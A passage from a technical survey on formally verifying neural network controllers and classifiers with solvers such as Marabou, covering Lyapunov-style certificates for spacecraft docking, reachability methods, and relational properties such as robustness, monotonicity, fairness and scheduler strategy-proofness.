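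The survey found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods, which makes tools hard to compare. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling how systems move, how uncertain their surroundings are and what should happen over time. They identify the amount of computation required as the main obstacle. For example, even the twelve-copy robot queries described above contain only 384 ReLUs, not many more than a single aircraft network, yet more than a quarter of them were still unanswered after 12 hours. Long runs, rare events and differences between the model and the real environment remain open problems. Control certificates can give strong guarantees over long runs without a long chain of network copies, but they too require assumptions about how the system behaves.

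## Safety without a time limit

A query with k network copies checks only the first k decisions. Invariants and k-induction remove this limit, but only if someone finds a property that the solver can prove over a few steps. A control certificate also removes it, and a neural network can learn one. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. If V has a lower bound and every decision outside the goal lowers it by a fixed amount, the system must eventually reach the goal.

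### The conditions on a certificate

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, consider systems that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Let x be the current state, π(x) the controller's action and x′ = f(x, π(x)) the next state. A function V with a lowest value is a reach-while-avoid certificate if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

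- V(x) ≤ β for every start state x
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

A run starts with V at β or below, and each decision lowers V. V therefore never rises to α, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on its way to the goal. If ψ is the lowest value of V, the system reaches the goal within (β − ψ)/ε decisions, because V would otherwise fall below ψ. The fixed decrease also rules out runs that approach the goal forever without reaching it, which a search for loops misses.

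The two-neuron network with output |x| can serve as both controller and certificate for a system whose next state is half the network's output, x′ = |x|/2. The system starts between −2 and 2, the goal is the range from −0.25 to 0.25, and states with |x| ≥ 3 are unsafe. V(x) = |x| is then a certificate with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 0.1. Outside the goal, |x| exceeds 0.25, so each step lowers V by more than 0.125, which is greater than ε. The certificate guarantees that the system will reach the goal within 2/0.1 = 20 decisions, although the slowest run needs three.

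When V is a neural network, each condition becomes a query that describes a violation:

| Condition | Query | Network copies |
|---|---|---|
| Low at the start | x is a start state and V(x) > β | Certificate once |
| High on unsafe states | x is unsafe and V(x) < α | Certificate once |
| Fixed decrease | x is outside the goal, V(x) ≤ β, x′ = f(x, π(x)) and V(x) − V(x′) < ε | Controller once, certificate twice |

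If all three queries are UNSAT, the guarantee covers runs of any length. It holds only until the system reaches the goal, because the third condition does not apply there. The system could later leave the goal and become unsafe, which is acceptable only if reaching the goal completes the task, as in docking.

### The docking task

Mandal and colleagues applied the method to a published benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another. The state consists of the approaching craft's position (x, y) relative to the target and its velocity in both directions. At each step, the controller chooses a thrust of −1 to 1 newton in each direction. The craft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with distance, from 0.2 metres per second at the target to 0.21 five metres away.

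Simulation alone was a poor guide to safety. Mandal and colleagues trained controllers of several sizes and simulated each from 4,000 starting points. With two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the controller docked in every run but stayed within the speed limit in only 30% of them. That share was 5% with 32 neurons per layer and 100% with 64.

Unrolling was impractical because docking took at least 50 steps on average. The chosen controller has two layers of 20 ReLUs, so 50 copies would contain 2,000 ReLUs, about five times as many as the largest robot queries. The certificate network has two layers of 30 ReLUs. The query for the fixed decrease uses one copy of the controller and two of the certificate network, so it has 160 ReLUs, plus the constraints that limit the thrust.

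They also tried k-induction with properties such as a decreasing distance to the target. Counterexamples kept appearing where the craft was already close to the target along one axis, because it then made complicated manoeuvres to align along the other. A certificate avoids this problem because V can fall even while the distance temporarily increases.

### Fitting the motion into linear constraints

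Marabou could represent the motion exactly because the benchmark already uses a linear model, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations for two craft in nearby orbits. With dots for rates of change, they are

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m, ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m,

where m is the mass of 12 kg, Fₓ and F_y are the thrusts, and n = 0.001027 radians per second describes the orbit. The thrust is constant during each step, so the equations have an exact solution for the state at the end of the step. The solution contains sines and cosines, but only of n times the length of a step, which is a fixed number. Each component of the next state is therefore a weighted sum of the current state and the thrusts. Limiting the thrust to its permitted range is piecewise linear, so Marabou handles that exactly too.

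The speed limit is not linear:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

Both square roots are lengths of vectors, and Mandal and colleagues bounded each length above and below with piecewise linear functions. They measured how far the vector extends in each of N evenly spaced directions. The largest of these values is a lower bound on the length, and dividing it by cos(π/N) gives an upper bound. With eight directions, the upper bound is at most 8.2% too high.

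The query uses the upper bound for the speed and the lower bound for the distance so that it catches every unsafe state. It also classifies some safe states near the limit as unsafe, which can cause false alarms. Mandal and colleagues also replaced the circular docking area, one metre across, with a square of side 0.7 metres that fits inside it.

The proof applies to this model and not directly to the spacecraft. The model leaves out disturbances, and the certificate covers safety only at the end of each step, so it does not rule out a brief violation between steps.

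Some changes to the original benchmark also made the controller easier to verify. Mandal and colleagues replaced its tanh functions with ReLUs, reduced its layers from 256 neurons to 20 and removed two inputs that depend non-linearly on the state. They also changed the reward to discourage spiral paths, and shortened the starting distance in the initial training from 150 metres to 5.

### Training until no counterexample remains

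After this initial training, Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together. The training penalises any start state where V exceeds β and any step where V falls by too little. The penalty is slightly stricter than the conditions, to leave a margin. Once it is zero at all the training points, Marabou searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the researchers add several points near the counterexample to the training data and train again. Adding only one point might correct the networks at that exact state and nowhere else. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violation, or after 12 hours.

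Each round of this procedure may change the controller as well as the certificate, so the controller it verifies may differ from the original. A developer who must keep the controller fixed could train only the certificate, but a valid certificate may not exist for that controller.

The basic version of the loop rarely succeeded, so Mandal and colleagues added filters. A short program checks whether a state is a goal state or an unsafe state before calling the certificate network. It returns −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe ones, with β = 1 and α just above 1. The second condition then holds automatically, so it needs no query. The filter also makes the third condition easier to learn. Without it, an untrained network might give some goal states a high value, so a step into the goal would appear to raise V.

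Filtering changes the query for the third condition, because the network's own output no longer matters on goal states or unsafe states. A violation now starts from a safe state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β and ends in one of two ways:

- the next state is unsafe
- the next state is outside the goal, and V has fallen by less than ε.

The table shows the number of successful trials for each method and the average time of the successful ones. The craft starts at rest, within the stated distance of the target along each axis. It must not drift more than a metre beyond the starting area.

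| Start area | No filters | Filters | Several certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | – |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | – |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours (two certificates) |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours (two) |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 3.0 hours (two) |
| 11 m | – | – | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours (five) |

### Joining several certificates

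The last column of the table comes from dividing the journey into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. The first pair, π₀ and V₀, covers a small area around the target. The second controller, π₁, only has to reach a safe state with V₀(x) ≤ β₀, because the first proof guarantees that π₀ can dock from there. A third stage can aim for the states that the second one covers, and so on. In operation, a simple program runs the current stage's controller until the craft reaches the next stage's region, then switches.

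For the 11-metre area, the stages covered 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres, and the fastest result took 5.7 hours. The composed times are somewhat optimistic because they count only the fastest successful trial of each earlier stage. The success rates cover only the last stage, although the 3-metre stage that began the chain failed in three of five trials. A user could expect times like these when running five trials at once, but may have to start again after running only one.

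The proof also guarantees only that the craft eventually docks, with no useful deadline. The required decrease in V, ε, was only 10⁻⁷ per step. If the lowest value of V is the −10 that the filter assigns to goal states, the certificate allows up to 110 million steps, whereas simulated runs with similar controllers took about 50. A larger ε would lower this limit but make the certificate harder to train.

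### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction proves safety without a certificate. The user chooses several predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the system's state, and groups together all states that satisfy the same ones. For each pair of groups, the verifier checks whether the controller can move the system from some state in the first group to some state in the second. If no chain of possible moves leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state, the system is safe for runs of any length.

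In the earlier example where x′ = |x| − 1, the system starts between 0 and 1, and states of 1.5 or more are bad. The predicates "x ≥ −1" and "x ≤ 1" give three groups: the states from −1 to 1, those above 1 and those below −1. Every start state is in the first group. Two queries check whether the system can move from there into either of the other groups. Both are UNSAT, so the system never reaches a bad state. The first group is an invariant, which the method found from the predicates. The single predicate "x < 1.5" would have failed, because the group of states that satisfy it includes −2.5, which leads to 1.5.

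Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied this method to learned policies that choose among a set of actions. They used Marabou for queries involving the network that faster tests could not settle. Each query needs only one decision, but m predicates can produce up to 2ᵐ groups, so the number of queries can become very large. The researchers supplied the predicates themselves in that study. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann later automated the choice by adding predicates whenever the method found an unsafe path that the real system could not follow.

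Abstraction is less well suited to proving progress. In the example, the system can always move from the first group back into the same group, but this doesn't show where it goes inside the group. Mandal and colleagues ran into this problem when they divided the docking states into grid cells and looked for cycles between cells. Even very small cells produced cycles that no real run followed, mainly where the craft was almost stationary near the target.

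### From a physical proof to a property of the network

Engineers have already proved which actions are safe in which states for many machines. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse such proofs for neural networks through a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, with a proof that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning directly about continuous motion. VerSAILLE then derives a property of the network alone, which requires it to choose a permitted action in every state that the proof covers.

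For example, suppose a car on cruise control is p metres behind another and closing the gap at v metres per second, and its brakes can reduce v by 5 metres per second every second. Full braking avoids a collision if p is greater than v²/10, so at v = 10 the car needs more than 10 metres. If it makes one decision per second and keeps its speed for the next second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres, so keeping its speed is safe only if p is more than 20 metres. A solver can prove the car safe forever by checking only that the network never chooses an action that leaves too small a gap.

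This check needs one copy of the network and no certificate, and it covers the motion between decisions as well. The difficulty is that the envelope contains squares such as v², which linear solvers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic:

1. It encloses the curved constraints between linear pieces and divides the input space so that each part has a simple linear query.
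2. The solver nnenum searches each part for violations.
3. Around each violation, Mosaic finds the region where all ReLUs keep the same phase and the network is a single linear function.
4. The general-purpose solver Z3 checks the original curved constraints in that region and rejects false alarms.

Z3 is fast enough in the last step because it no longer has to handle the ReLUs. The experiments don't use Marabou, although Mosaic's design would in principle allow other solvers of linear queries.

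Teuber and colleagues checked networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each has 270 ReLUs, nearly as many as one ACAS Xu network. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. The system uses these two networks after advising a pilot not to climb or not to descend. For one of them, the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof depended on Z3.

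The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, a network issued a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two positive results are narrow because they exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and both networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

VerSAILLE suits systems with well-understood physics and a known safe strategy. The hard part is proving the envelope, and a developer of a new kind of machine may not have that proof. Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, also connects network properties to proofs about whole systems, but Teuber and colleagues point out that it accepts only linear properties.

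### Newer methods for feedback loops

Several methods from 2026 handle systems with nonlinear dynamics, where Marabou is weakest. Two of them again cover only a fixed number of steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) works forward from the start to calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach, and backward from the goal to calculate a set of states from which the system is certain to reach it. If the forward set lies inside the backward set, every run reaches the goal. For safety, FABRIC calculates the states that could lead to an unsafe one and checks that the forward set does not overlap them.

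FABRIC uses Gurobi for these calculations. It was 4 to 8 times as fast as forward analysis alone on a car model over 50 steps, but 3 to 5 times slower on an easy moving-cart benchmark because of the extra backward analysis.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, which carries linear bounds through the network and the motion together for every step of a run. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron's range or the range of a state partway through the run. It runs on graphics processors and accepts activation functions other than ReLU. CLIPPER produced a result for 10 of 12 benchmark problems, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. It was up to 1,000 times faster than the two that rely on exact optimisation, as FABRIC does.

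One of the two problems it could not solve was spacecraft docking over 40 steps, and none of the other five tools solved it either. This result is the closest there is to a comparison with the certificates of Mandal and colleagues, which cover docking for any number of steps. But the benchmark's controller was fixed in advance, while Mandal and colleagues trained theirs until the proof succeeded, so the result does not show that certificates are stronger in general.

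*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) also certified docking by changing the controller. Its method, ReachECO, calculates the reachable states step by step. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for an earlier decision it can change to avoid the violation, and changes only that decision. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the proof holds without a time limit. ReachECO certified three docking controllers as safe until they docked. In the controller that behaved most unsafely in simulation, it changed less than 0.001% of the regions into which the controller divides its inputs.

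These controllers are circuits of lookup tables rather than ordinary neural networks, and they choose one fixed action in each region. This makes them much easier to analyse, but it also complicates Kresse and colleagues' direct comparison with VerSAILLE's tool on cruise control. ReachECO took about 2 seconds for repair and proof, while repeatedly checking and retraining a ReLU network with VerSAILLE's tool took about 29 minutes on average. ReachECO also used a graphics processor, so the difference does not come from the method alone.

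The closest alternative to Marabou for checking certificates is α,β-CROWN, one of the tools that solved every aircraft problem in the 2026 competition. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to state such conditions for it. The tool checks inequalities over a box B of states, but a certificate usually has to hold only where V is below some level ρ. The user therefore asks it to prove, for every x in B, that

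V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B.

Here V must fall by at least a fraction κ at each step. With κ = 0.1, it falls to 35% of its original value or less in ten steps. This proportional decrease proves that the system settles towards a resting point, whereas a fixed decrease proves that it enters a goal region after a limited number of steps. Li and colleagues give similar conditions for continuous motion and for systems with disturbances.

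α,β-CROWN accepts sines, cosines, products and many other functions directly. When its bounds are too loose, it divides the box, and it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. This works well for certificates because a controlled system often has only a few state variables. Marabou's support for such functions is much weaker. Li and colleagues also argue that exact solvers scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware.

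| Method | Time covered | Motion | Main solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid certificates (docking study) | Until the goal | Linear | Marabou, with Gurobi |
| Predicate abstraction | Unlimited | Linear steps | Marabou |
| VerSAILLE | Unlimited | Any with a proved envelope | nnenum and Z3 |
| FABRIC | Fixed number of steps | Non-linear | Gurobi |
| CLIPPER | Fixed number of steps | Non-linear | Its own bound propagation |
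| ReachECO | Unlimited if the reachable set stops growing | Non-linear | Its own reachability analysis |
| Certificates with α,β-CROWN | Unlimited | Non-linear | α,β-CROWN |

The experiments with FABRIC, CLIPPER and ReachECO did not include Marabou, so it is unknown how much slower Marabou would be on the same certificate. For a new system with curved motion or a large network, α,β-CROWN is the more natural choice. Marabou remains a reasonable choice when the motion is linear and the networks are small ReLU networks, as in the docking study. It can then represent the whole step exactly, and each counterexample to the fixed decrease is a real state that can be used in training. Since that study, reusing conflicts between queries has also reduced the computation these checks need.

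## Properties that compare two runs of a network

A relational property is a requirement on how the outputs of two or more runs of a network compare. For example, the value of a control certificate has to fall from one state to the next, so the query that checks this compares two runs of the certificate network. Many requirements on controllers and classifiers are also relational, such as the requirement that a video player should not lower its picture quality because the connection has improved.

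### Two copies with linked inputs

To check a relational property, the user puts two copies of the network into one query, a technique called self-composition. The copies have the same weights and biases but separate variables. Constraints link the two inputs, and the output constraints describe a forbidden combination of results. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that satisfies all of these constraints.

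Two copies of the two-neuron network give y = |x| and y′ = |x′|. Suppose the output must never fall when the input rises from x to x′. A violation between −1 and 1 must satisfy

−1 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 1 and y′ ≤ y − 0.1.

The margin of 0.1 avoids the strict inequality y′ < y. The query is SAT, for example with x = −0.5 and x′ = 0. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the query is UNSAT.

The table gives four common relational properties. Inputs that a row does not mention are equal in both runs.

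| Property | Link between the inputs | Requirement on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ | y′ ≥ y |
| Global robustness | xₖ − δ ≤ x′ₖ ≤ xₖ + δ for every input k | yⱼ − ε ≤ y′ⱼ ≤ yⱼ + ε for every output j |
| Independence from a protected attribute s | s′ ≠ s | label(x′) = label(x) |
| Strategy-proofness against user a | c′ ≥ c, where c is what a claims to need | If winner(x) ≠ a, then winner(x′) ≠ a |

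Strategy-proofness means that users of a shared system cannot gain by misstating their needs. The formula covers only overstatement.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses properties that compare two runs with auxiliary networks instead of separate constraints. The first auxiliary network generates the related inputs and passes each to its own copy of the network under test. The second computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the copies' outputs meet the requirement. For global robustness, the first network takes an input x and a shift of at most δ in each coordinate, and outputs x and the shifted input. The second computes the allowed output difference ε minus the largest absolute difference between corresponding outputs.

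Both auxiliary networks are exact, because Boetius and Leue construct them by hand instead of training them. A maximum, for instance, needs only one ReLU, since max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. The property to verify is then an ordinary input–output property of the combined network, that its output is never negative. Boetius and Leue ran no solver, but they suggest α,β-CROWN, which accepts networks with arbitrary connections between layers. Marabou can take the linking constraints directly, so it does not need the auxiliary networks for these properties.

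Their printed formula for monotonicity contains a mistake that is also easy to make in a query. It requires one input to rise but does not hold the other inputs equal. Any two situations with the same value of that input must then produce the same output, so the network would have to ignore all its other inputs.

### Global and local robustness

Local robustness also compares two inputs, but one is a fixed example with a known label, so the query needs only one copy of the network, for the altered input. Global robustness lets both inputs vary, so a proof covers every pair of nearby inputs in the region, including pairs far from any example.

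The requirement cannot simply be that nearby inputs always receive the same label because, as Boetius and Leue point out, this would force the network to give every input the same label. Any two inputs in a connected region can be joined by a chain of steps no longer than δ, and the label may not change at any step. A useful classifier has boundaries between labels, and inputs on either side of one can be arbitrarily close together.

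Katz and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by limiting the change in each output score to ε, as in the table. Another solution is to add an extra label for inputs near a boundary and exempt those inputs from the comparison.

Reluplex could prove global robustness only on small networks. Katz and colleagues said this was because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. For one aircraft network, the query would have 600 ReLUs, few of which would have a fixed phase at the start.

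The two-neuron network illustrates the second reason. Around the fixed input 0.5 with δ = 0.1, every permitted input is positive, so the phases of both ReLUs are known and the solver needs no case split. Now suppose x and x′ can be any values between −1 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, and the solver must check whether y can exceed y′ by 0.2. The linear bounds from earlier allow y = 1 and y′ = 0 even when x and x′ are both 0, so they cannot rule out a difference of 0.2. The solver has to split on the sign of x. If x is positive, y equals x. Since y′ is never less than x′, y − y′ is at most x − x′, which is at most 0.1. The negative case works the same way.

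Boetius and Leue cite more recent specialised methods that have verified global robustness and fairness. They suggest that trained networks may use far fewer combinations of ReLU phases than their size allows, which would make the search easier than in the worst case.

### One query per forbidden pair of decisions

Zangooei and colleagues built a tool called diffRL to check relational properties of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Let π(x) be the controller's decision in situation x. The general requirement is that

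f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every x in a stated region and every permitted shift s. For robustness, f is the absolute difference between the two decisions. For a decision that should rise with one input, f has to be π(x) − π(x + s), so that d limits how far the decision may fall. The paper's general definition prints this difference the other way round, which would limit how far the decision may rise, but its examples use the correct direction.

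The controller's decision is the output with the highest score, which most solvers cannot express directly. diffRL therefore creates one query for each forbidden pair of decisions. For example, Pensieve, a controller that selects the quality of streamed video, chooses among six levels from 240p to 1440p. One of its queries requires 720p to have the highest score in the first copy of the network and 240p in the second, which takes five inequalities per copy. The property fails exactly when at least one of these queries is SAT.

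For n ordered decisions, the number of pairs in which the decision falls by d levels or more is

(n − d)(n − d + 1)/2.

CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users, gives larger numbers:

| Controller | Decisions n | Tolerance d | Pairs that differ by d or more | Pairs that differ by more than d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| CMARS, smaller version | 15 | 8 | 28 | 21 |
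| CMARS, larger version | 30 | 16 | 105 | 91 |

Zangooei and colleagues write that a change of more than d is a violation, but the query counts they report (6, 28 and 105) match a change of d or more. Their list of Pensieve's forbidden pairs includes 720p with 240p, a difference of exactly three levels, and one CMARS counterexample differs by exactly eight units. An UNSAT result therefore proves a slightly stronger property than the one they describe. Robustness requires twice as many queries, because a change in either direction counts.

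Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so its properties need no division into pairs. The network computes the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the controller draws its action at random from this distribution. A violation requires a mean of at least 0.25 in one run and at most −0.25 in the other. Two independent draws would then have opposite signs, in the forbidden order, at least 48% of the time. (The paper gives about 40%, but its own formula yields 48%.)

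### Pensieve, CMARS and Aurora

Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of each controller. They allowed the listed inputs to change by at most 0.01.

| Controller | Change between the runs | Forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Measured throughput rises | Quality falls by three levels or more |
| Pensieve | More video in the buffer | Quality falls by three levels or more |
| Pensieve | Small changes to any inputs | Quality changes by three levels or more |
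| CMARS | Other groups need more capacity | This group's allocation rises by d or more |
| CMARS | Signal quality falls | Allocation falls by d or more |
| CMARS | Small changes to any inputs | Allocation changes by d or more |
| Aurora | More of the sent packets arrive | A clear increase in rate becomes a clear decrease |
| Aurora | Delays fall towards their minimum | A clear increase in rate becomes a clear decrease |
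| Aurora | Small changes to any inputs | The direction of the rate change reverses |

The guarantee for a rise of 0.01 in an input doesn't extend to larger rises, because the property tolerates some drop in the decision. Pensieve may lower the quality by two levels at each step, so a rise of 0.02 could lower it by four levels without breaking the property. If the property allowed no drop, a chain of 0.01 steps would extend the guarantee to any larger rise.

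For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons at several stages of training, and varied how much of each input's range the queries covered. Most queries were answered at 60% and 80% coverage, but many more timed out at 100%. The smaller version earned almost the same reward in training but had about 45% fewer unanswered queries on the throughput property. On the larger version, violations of this property became rarer as training went on, but a few remained at the end. Some queries that had been UNSAT became SAT after further training, so developers need to repeat the check whenever they retrain.

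These percentages overstate how much of the input space the proofs cover. At 60%, the queries exclude the lowest and highest fifths of each input's range. Aurora has nine inputs, so 70% coverage of each includes only about 4% of the possible combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The excluded parts also contain the extreme situations. For example, Pensieve's buffer property is meant to prevent interruptions when the buffer is nearly empty, but queries at 60% coverage exclude nearly empty buffers.

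Another weakness of the throughput property is that it raises the measured throughput but leaves the download times unchanged. In a real connection, a video chunk of the same size downloads faster when throughput rises. A counterexample may therefore be impossible in practice, and an UNSAT result does not cover the pairs of situations that do occur. A better property would lower the download time as the throughput rises, although this relation is not linear.

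In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 in the inputs moved the allocation from 3 units to 29 in a version of CMARS with two hidden layers and 30 possible allocations. Few devices were active and traffic was light, so the immediate effect would be wasted capacity. In another, a version with 15 possible allocations switched from 9 units to 1 while queues were about half full and the group had recently received worse service than promised. This error looks more harmful, because the group would lose most of its capacity when it needed it.

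With 15 allocations, the three-layer version of CMARS had considerably more violations than the two-layer version, and more of its queries went unanswered.

### Three solvers on the same queries

Zangooei and colleagues gave each solver 600 seconds per query. They ran Marabou 2.0 in its Split-and-Conquer mode with default settings, and Gurobi with 28 threads after a bound analysis had fixed some ReLUs. They modified α,β-CROWN to use the output constraints when tightening bounds and to divide the input region at the same time.

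| Networks | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Could not load them | Answered some queries that α,β-CROWN did not | Answered some queries that Gurobi did not |
| CMARS, two layers | Some timeouts | Answered every query | Some timeouts |
| CMARS, three layers, 15 allocations | Found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi | Some timeouts | Some timeouts |
| CMARS, three layers, 30 allocations | As many violations as Gurobi, fewer proofs | Some timeouts | Finished every query |
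| Aurora, 70% coverage | Proved all three properties | Proved all three | Proved all three |
| Aurora, 100% coverage | Timed out on all three | Found violations of all three | Timed out on all three |

No solver was best in all cases. For about 60% of the resolved queries on the larger Pensieve network, and about 35% on the smaller one, only one of the two usable solvers found an answer before timing out. Running several solvers is therefore worthwhile for queries of this kind, especially on larger networks.

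The comparison is less informative about which solver is fastest in general. Although Zangooei and colleagues tuned α,β-CROWN more than Marabou, they list only a CPU for the experiments, and α,β-CROWN gains much of its speed from GPUs. They also report that α,β-CROWN finished every query on the three-layer CMARS network with 30 allocations, and that it generally found fewer violations than Marabou. If both statements apply to this network, either the solvers disagreed on at least one query or some finished queries had no conclusive answer.

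The timeouts show that two-run queries can be hard to solve. Two copies of a three-layer CMARS network contain only 192 ReLUs, fewer than a single aircraft network, but the inputs range over a much larger region than in most of the aircraft properties.

Marabou could not load the 2026 version of Pensieve, although Eliyahu and colleagues had analysed Pensieve with Marabou in 2021. The 2026 version divides its 25 inputs into six groups and sends each group to a separate layer. Marabou does not support this input slicing when it reads a network. The solver itself should have no difficulty with slicing, which only determines which variables appear in which equations. In Marabou 2.0, users can either load a network from a file or enter its constraints through a Python interface (Wu and colleagues). Entering Pensieve's constraints by hand would probably have avoided the problem, but it would have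 taken more work.

### Decima: a scheduler that users might deceive

The study of Decima used this manual method on a far more complicated network. Decima chooses which job a shared computing cluster runs next. Each job is a graph of stages, where an arrow from one stage to another means that the second needs the first's results. Decima scores every stage that is ready to run, and the cluster starts the one with the highest score.

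Decima is a graph neural network, a type of network whose structure follows the graph it receives. Each stage passes information to its neighbours through the same small networks, f and g. If xᵢ holds the features of stage i, its internal description is

eᵢ = g(sum of f(eⱼ) over the neighbours j) + xᵢ.

Writing out these steps in order for a fixed set of jobs turns Decima into an ordinary feed-forward network with some connections that skip layers. The networks in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) had 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activation functions separately. The median network had 5,845 leaky ReLUs with five jobs and 10,997 with ten. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

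ONNX, the usual file format for neural networks, does not represent graph networks easily, so the researchers entered Decima and the property into Marabou as individual constraints. Marabou could then reconstruct the layers from these constraints for its bound analysis. The researchers' tool, vegas, adds several techniques for deep networks and passes any unresolved query to Gurobi for an exact search.

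Strategy-proofness here concerns a job that Decima does not currently choose. For each ready stage, the job's owner may claim up to 20 times the true number of tasks and total running time, but may not lower the average time per task. If a stage has 10 tasks that take 100 seconds in total, the owner could claim 200 tasks and 2,000 seconds. The property holds if none of the job's stages then receives the highest score. Unlike robustness, this property allows other decisions to change.

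This check needs only one copy of the network because each query fixes the true set of jobs, so Decima's decision on that set is already known. A global version would also vary the true set, which would require a second copy. The condition on average times would then become non-linear, because the true values would no longer be constants. Wu, Barrett and colleagues define this version but do not test it.

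An ordinary bound analysis lost too much precision over 140 layers, so vegas also works backward from the violation. It calculates which values each neuron would need for the violation to occur and compares them with the values that the inputs allow. In the paper's small example, one neuron would have to be at or below −1.5, but the inputs only allow values from −0.1 to 1, so no violation exists. With a limit of one hour per query, repeated forward and backward analysis raised the number of solved queries from 26 to 49 out of 66 with five jobs, and from 207 to 226 out of 232 with ten.

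When several stages of the suspicious job are ready, vegas can also check them together by replacing them with one imaginary stage that can take any of their values. If this stage can't win, neither can any of the real ones. This roughly halved the running time on the ten-job queries with at least four such stages.

Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 violations and 28 queries without an answer. These numbers add up to 305, but there were only 298 queries, so at least one of them is wrong. If the counts of proofs and violations are right, the property held in about 93% of the queries with an answer. This is not an estimate of how often users could deceive Decima in practice, because they deliberately chose situations in which the two leading jobs had close scores.

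Wu and colleagues also checked sequences of five decisions, where exaggerating up to ten times the true values might help a job a few steps later. Encoding a full copy of Decima for every step was so slow that 15 of 55 test cases reached the two-hour limit. Starting a stage changes only the job it belongs to, so vegas reuses the encoding of all the other jobs. With this change, every case finished in time. The researchers then checked strategy-proofness over all five decisions in 30 of these cases, proving it in 22 and finding violations in 8. A simpler encoding that left out earlier decisions proved it in only 19 and could not confirm any violations.

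The property does not cover deception in which a user makes a job look shorter than it is. Decima is designed to finish jobs quickly, so a user might expect to gain more this way. Checking this strategy would require the same kind of query with lower limits on the claimed values.

### Ignoring decisions with low confidence

Classifiers have boundaries between labels, so a global property has to tolerate some changes of label. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, compare two inputs only if the network is confident about at least one of them:

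if x and x′ are close and conf(x) > κ, then label(x) = label(x′).

The softmax function converts the scores z₁ to zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of these numbers. In a fairness check, two inputs are "close" if they differ in a protected attribute such as gender and their other values are nearly or exactly equal.

Athavale and colleagues ran Marabou on two copies of the network, with one query for each label the first copy might choose. Their version of Marabou had no softmax, so they approximated it with a combination of maximum functions and a sigmoid made of 35 straight pieces. With two classes, this gives almost the exact confidence, but a user could avoid the approximation because confidence then depends only on the difference between the scores. For example, it exceeds 0.75 exactly when the scores differ by more than ln 3 (about 1.10).

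With more classes, the approximation can be too low by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small error from the straight pieces. This is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove the property at threshold κ, the user has to lower the threshold in the query by this amount, and the guarantee requires an approximate confidence above 0.5. With ten classes, no threshold can satisfy this, so the method is limited to classifiers with few labels.

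The experiments used networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on four public collections of personal data. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, Marabou found nearby pairs with different labels when the threshold was below 0.7. It proved that no such pairs exist above 0.75, even for large differences between the inputs. A binary search for the lowest safe threshold took 45 seconds. The fairness results were more varied:

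| Data | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
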